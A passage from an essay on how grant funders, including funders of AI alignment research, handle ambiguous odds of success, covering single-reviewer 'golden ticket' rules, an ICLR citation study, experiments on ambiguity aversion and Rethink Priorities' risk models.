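This is a more restrictive version of the champion procedure in the table. With only one vote, a reviewer has to choose the proposal she believes in most and can't approve every proposal she puts above the break-even probability. The reviewer who estimates a 10 percent chance of success might vote for a different agenda that she puts at 15 percent.

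The timing of the vote also matters. Feliciani (2026), in *Wildcard in the review panel*, distinguishes votes cast before reviewers know their colleagues' opinions from those cast during or after a panel discussion. Reviewers who vote early are less influenced by others but may waste the vote on a proposal that would have won anyway. Reviewers who vote late can avoid this but may be deterred by learning that everyone else dislikes the proposal.

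The NSF, which funds most fields of science in the United States, plans to experiment with golden tickets for exceptional proposals that might not survive panel consensus. Stone (2026) described the plan in a statement of September 10, 2026, *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*. Stone added that every funded proposal must still meet a standard of scientific rigor, so the tickets would not override every objection.

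There is little evidence about whether golden tickets pick better research. Aarhus University's *Experiential affordances of research grant conditions* reports interviews with 24 Villum Experiment grantees, who saw mainstream funding as conservative and controlling. Because the interviews covered only grantees, they can't show what the program would have achieved by funding other applicants. Wang notes that no published evaluation compares the results of single-reviewer overrides with those of other selection rules. Feliciani expects such an evaluation to take many years, because few projects win funding only through a golden ticket.

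Wang therefore tested the reasoning behind golden tickets on papers instead of grants. The International Conference on Learning Representations, a large machine learning conference, publishes reviewers' scores for rejected as well as accepted submissions. Wang took 10,625 rejected submissions from 2017 to 2024 and asked which ones the conference should have accepted if it had had more places. One rule selected the papers with the highest average scores. Another used the gap between a paper's two highest scores, adjusted for its average score and number of reviewers, to identify papers with a lone supporter.

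With enough extra places to accept 10 percent more papers, those with the best average scores later ranked 7.75 percentile points higher in citations than those with a lone supporter (95 percent interval 4.35 to 11.09). Choosing papers with a lone supporter was equivalent to a lottery, to within 5 percentile points. Choosing those with the highest single score beat a lottery, but that score had no clear advantage once Wang accounted for the average.

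This is the best available evidence against assuming that a lone enthusiast knows something the panel has missed. It is weaker evidence about speculative grants, because Wang's outcome measure was the average citation percentile, which one great success can raise only slightly. Suppose one rule selects 99 papers at the 50th percentile and one at the 100th, and another selects 100 papers at the 60th. The second rule scores 9.5 points higher, even if the one outstanding paper matters more than all the others combined. A funder who hopes that one success in a hundred will justify all her grants cares most about that paper.

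The reviewers also scored finished papers and didn't have to choose where to use a single vote. A reviewer with only one vote might choose more carefully than one who just gives a high score. The evidence from people who make such choices is limited but somewhat encouraging. Wang cites research on ARPA-E, a US agency for energy technology, whose program directors choose projects themselves. They favored proposals that reviewers disagreed about, and the resulting portfolio showed no significant loss in short-term performance.

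### Ambiguity as a preference and as an excuse

Experiments on individual choices separate ambiguity from risk more cleanly than grant records do. In *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?* (2020), Berger and Bosetti tested policymakers at the 2015 UN climate conference in Paris and found that they were generally averse to ambiguity. Franzoni and Stephan cite the paper for a choice much like the one a divided grant panel faces. People would rather draw from an urn in which half the balls are red and half are black than from an urn that one expert says is all red and another says is all black. Policymakers' skill with numbers was related to their attitudes to multi-stage risks but not to ambiguity, so the aversion doesn't seem to come just from difficulty with arithmetic.

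Other experiments suggest that people can change their attitude to unknown odds when it suits them. In Haisley and Weber's *Self-Serving Interpretations of Ambiguity in Other-Regarding Behavior* (2010), participants chose between a fairly equal division of money and a less generous one in which the other person's payment depended on a lottery. They chose the less generous division more often when the lottery's odds were unknown than when the odds were known to be 50 percent. When the odds were unknown, they also overestimated what the lottery would pay the other person. This favorable treatment of unknown odds, the opposite of ambiguity aversion, disappeared when participants had to act consistently with the attitudes they had shown earlier.

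Garcia, Massoni and Villeval's *Ambiguity and Excuse-Driven Behavior in Charitable Giving* (2020) found that people also use ambiguity as an excuse to donate less, especially when the cost of donating is ambiguous. But known risks were about as effective an excuse. So a donor who says she can't support research with unknown odds might have found another reason to refuse if the odds had been known.

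These findings describe how people choose, but a funder can't justify a cautious rule just by showing that most people are cautious, since many people also make predictable mistakes with known probabilities. Ellsberg's evidence is more relevant to justification, because some of his subjects kept their choices after he explained how they conflicted with the axioms. Even so, it shows only that people can endorse such a preference on reflection when they bet for their own money. A funder spends money to benefit other people, who may not share her discomfort with unknown odds.

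The experiments on excuses suggest two ways she can check her own reasoning. She can write down how she will treat a wide range before she knows which proposals have one. She can also ask whether she would be as cautious if the agenda were her usual grant and the program were the new one. If her caution always favors the project she already preferred, ambiguity is probably not the real reason for her decision.

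### How Rethink Priorities models ambiguity aversion

A few organisations have tried to calculate what ambiguity aversion implies for donors. *Causes and uncertainty*, by Rethink Priorities, a research group that advises donors, distinguishes ambiguity aversion from two kinds of risk aversion. One gives extra weight to the worst states of the world, which favours work on preventing catastrophes. The other gives extra weight to the chance that a donation achieves nothing or does harm.

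Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* applies these attitudes to hypothetical projects that reduce the risk of existential and other catastrophes. "Risky" projects have a larger expected effect than "conservative" ones, but they are less likely to have any effect and might increase the danger. The effects last 10,000 to 100,000 years in the long-term versions and 100 to 1,000 years in the near-term versions.

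To model ambiguity aversion, the report produces many estimates of the expected difference a project makes, then combines them with disproportionate weight on the worst. This is less extreme than Γ-maximin, which would use only the worst estimate. The following scores show orders of magnitude for every $1,000 spent, so that 3 means at least 1,000 units of value and a negative score means that the project is worse than doing nothing:

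| Project | Expected value | Lower ambiguity aversion | Higher ambiguity aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, long-term | 5 | 3 | −5 |
| Conservative, long-term | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Risky, near-term | 3 | 1 | −3 |
| Conservative, near-term | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Campaigns for cage-free hens | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The long-term risky project ranks first by expected value, second under lower ambiguity aversion and last under higher ambiguity aversion. The conservative projects' scores stay the same in all three cases. Ambiguity aversion therefore counts against projects that could plausibly either help or do harm, rather than against all work on existential risk.

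This result depends on the possibility of harm. In the running example, no amount of ambiguity aversion could make the agenda rank below doing nothing until the funder included a chance of harm. A donor applying Rethink Priorities' results to an alignment agenda should therefore first ask how likely the agenda is to backfire, since that matters more here than whether its chance of success is 1 or 3 percent.

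Rethink Priorities warns that many of the model's inputs are guesses and that readers should treat the results as conditional on them. The model also draws its estimates from a distribution, so a donor who can't assign weights to the parts of her range has the same difficulty with it as with the smooth ambiguity model.

### What alignment funders publish

Funders of speculative alignment research publish less about ambiguity than about risk. For example, Coefficient Giving's essay on hits-based giving doesn't give a rule for deciding on a grant that looks better than the alternative at one end of the plausible range for its chance of success and worse at the other.

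The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder of AI safety work, has been more explicit about disagreement. In its S-process, several recommenders each specify how valuable successive amounts of money would be to each applicant. The fund says it designed the process to favor proposals that at least one recommender is excited about over those that every recommender likes. This is close to the champion procedure, and it would help an agenda that one reviewer gives a 10 percent chance of success and most others doubt. But the process combines valuations that recommenders have already made, so a recommender whose own range runs from 0.1 to 10 percent still has to decide how much to value the grant.
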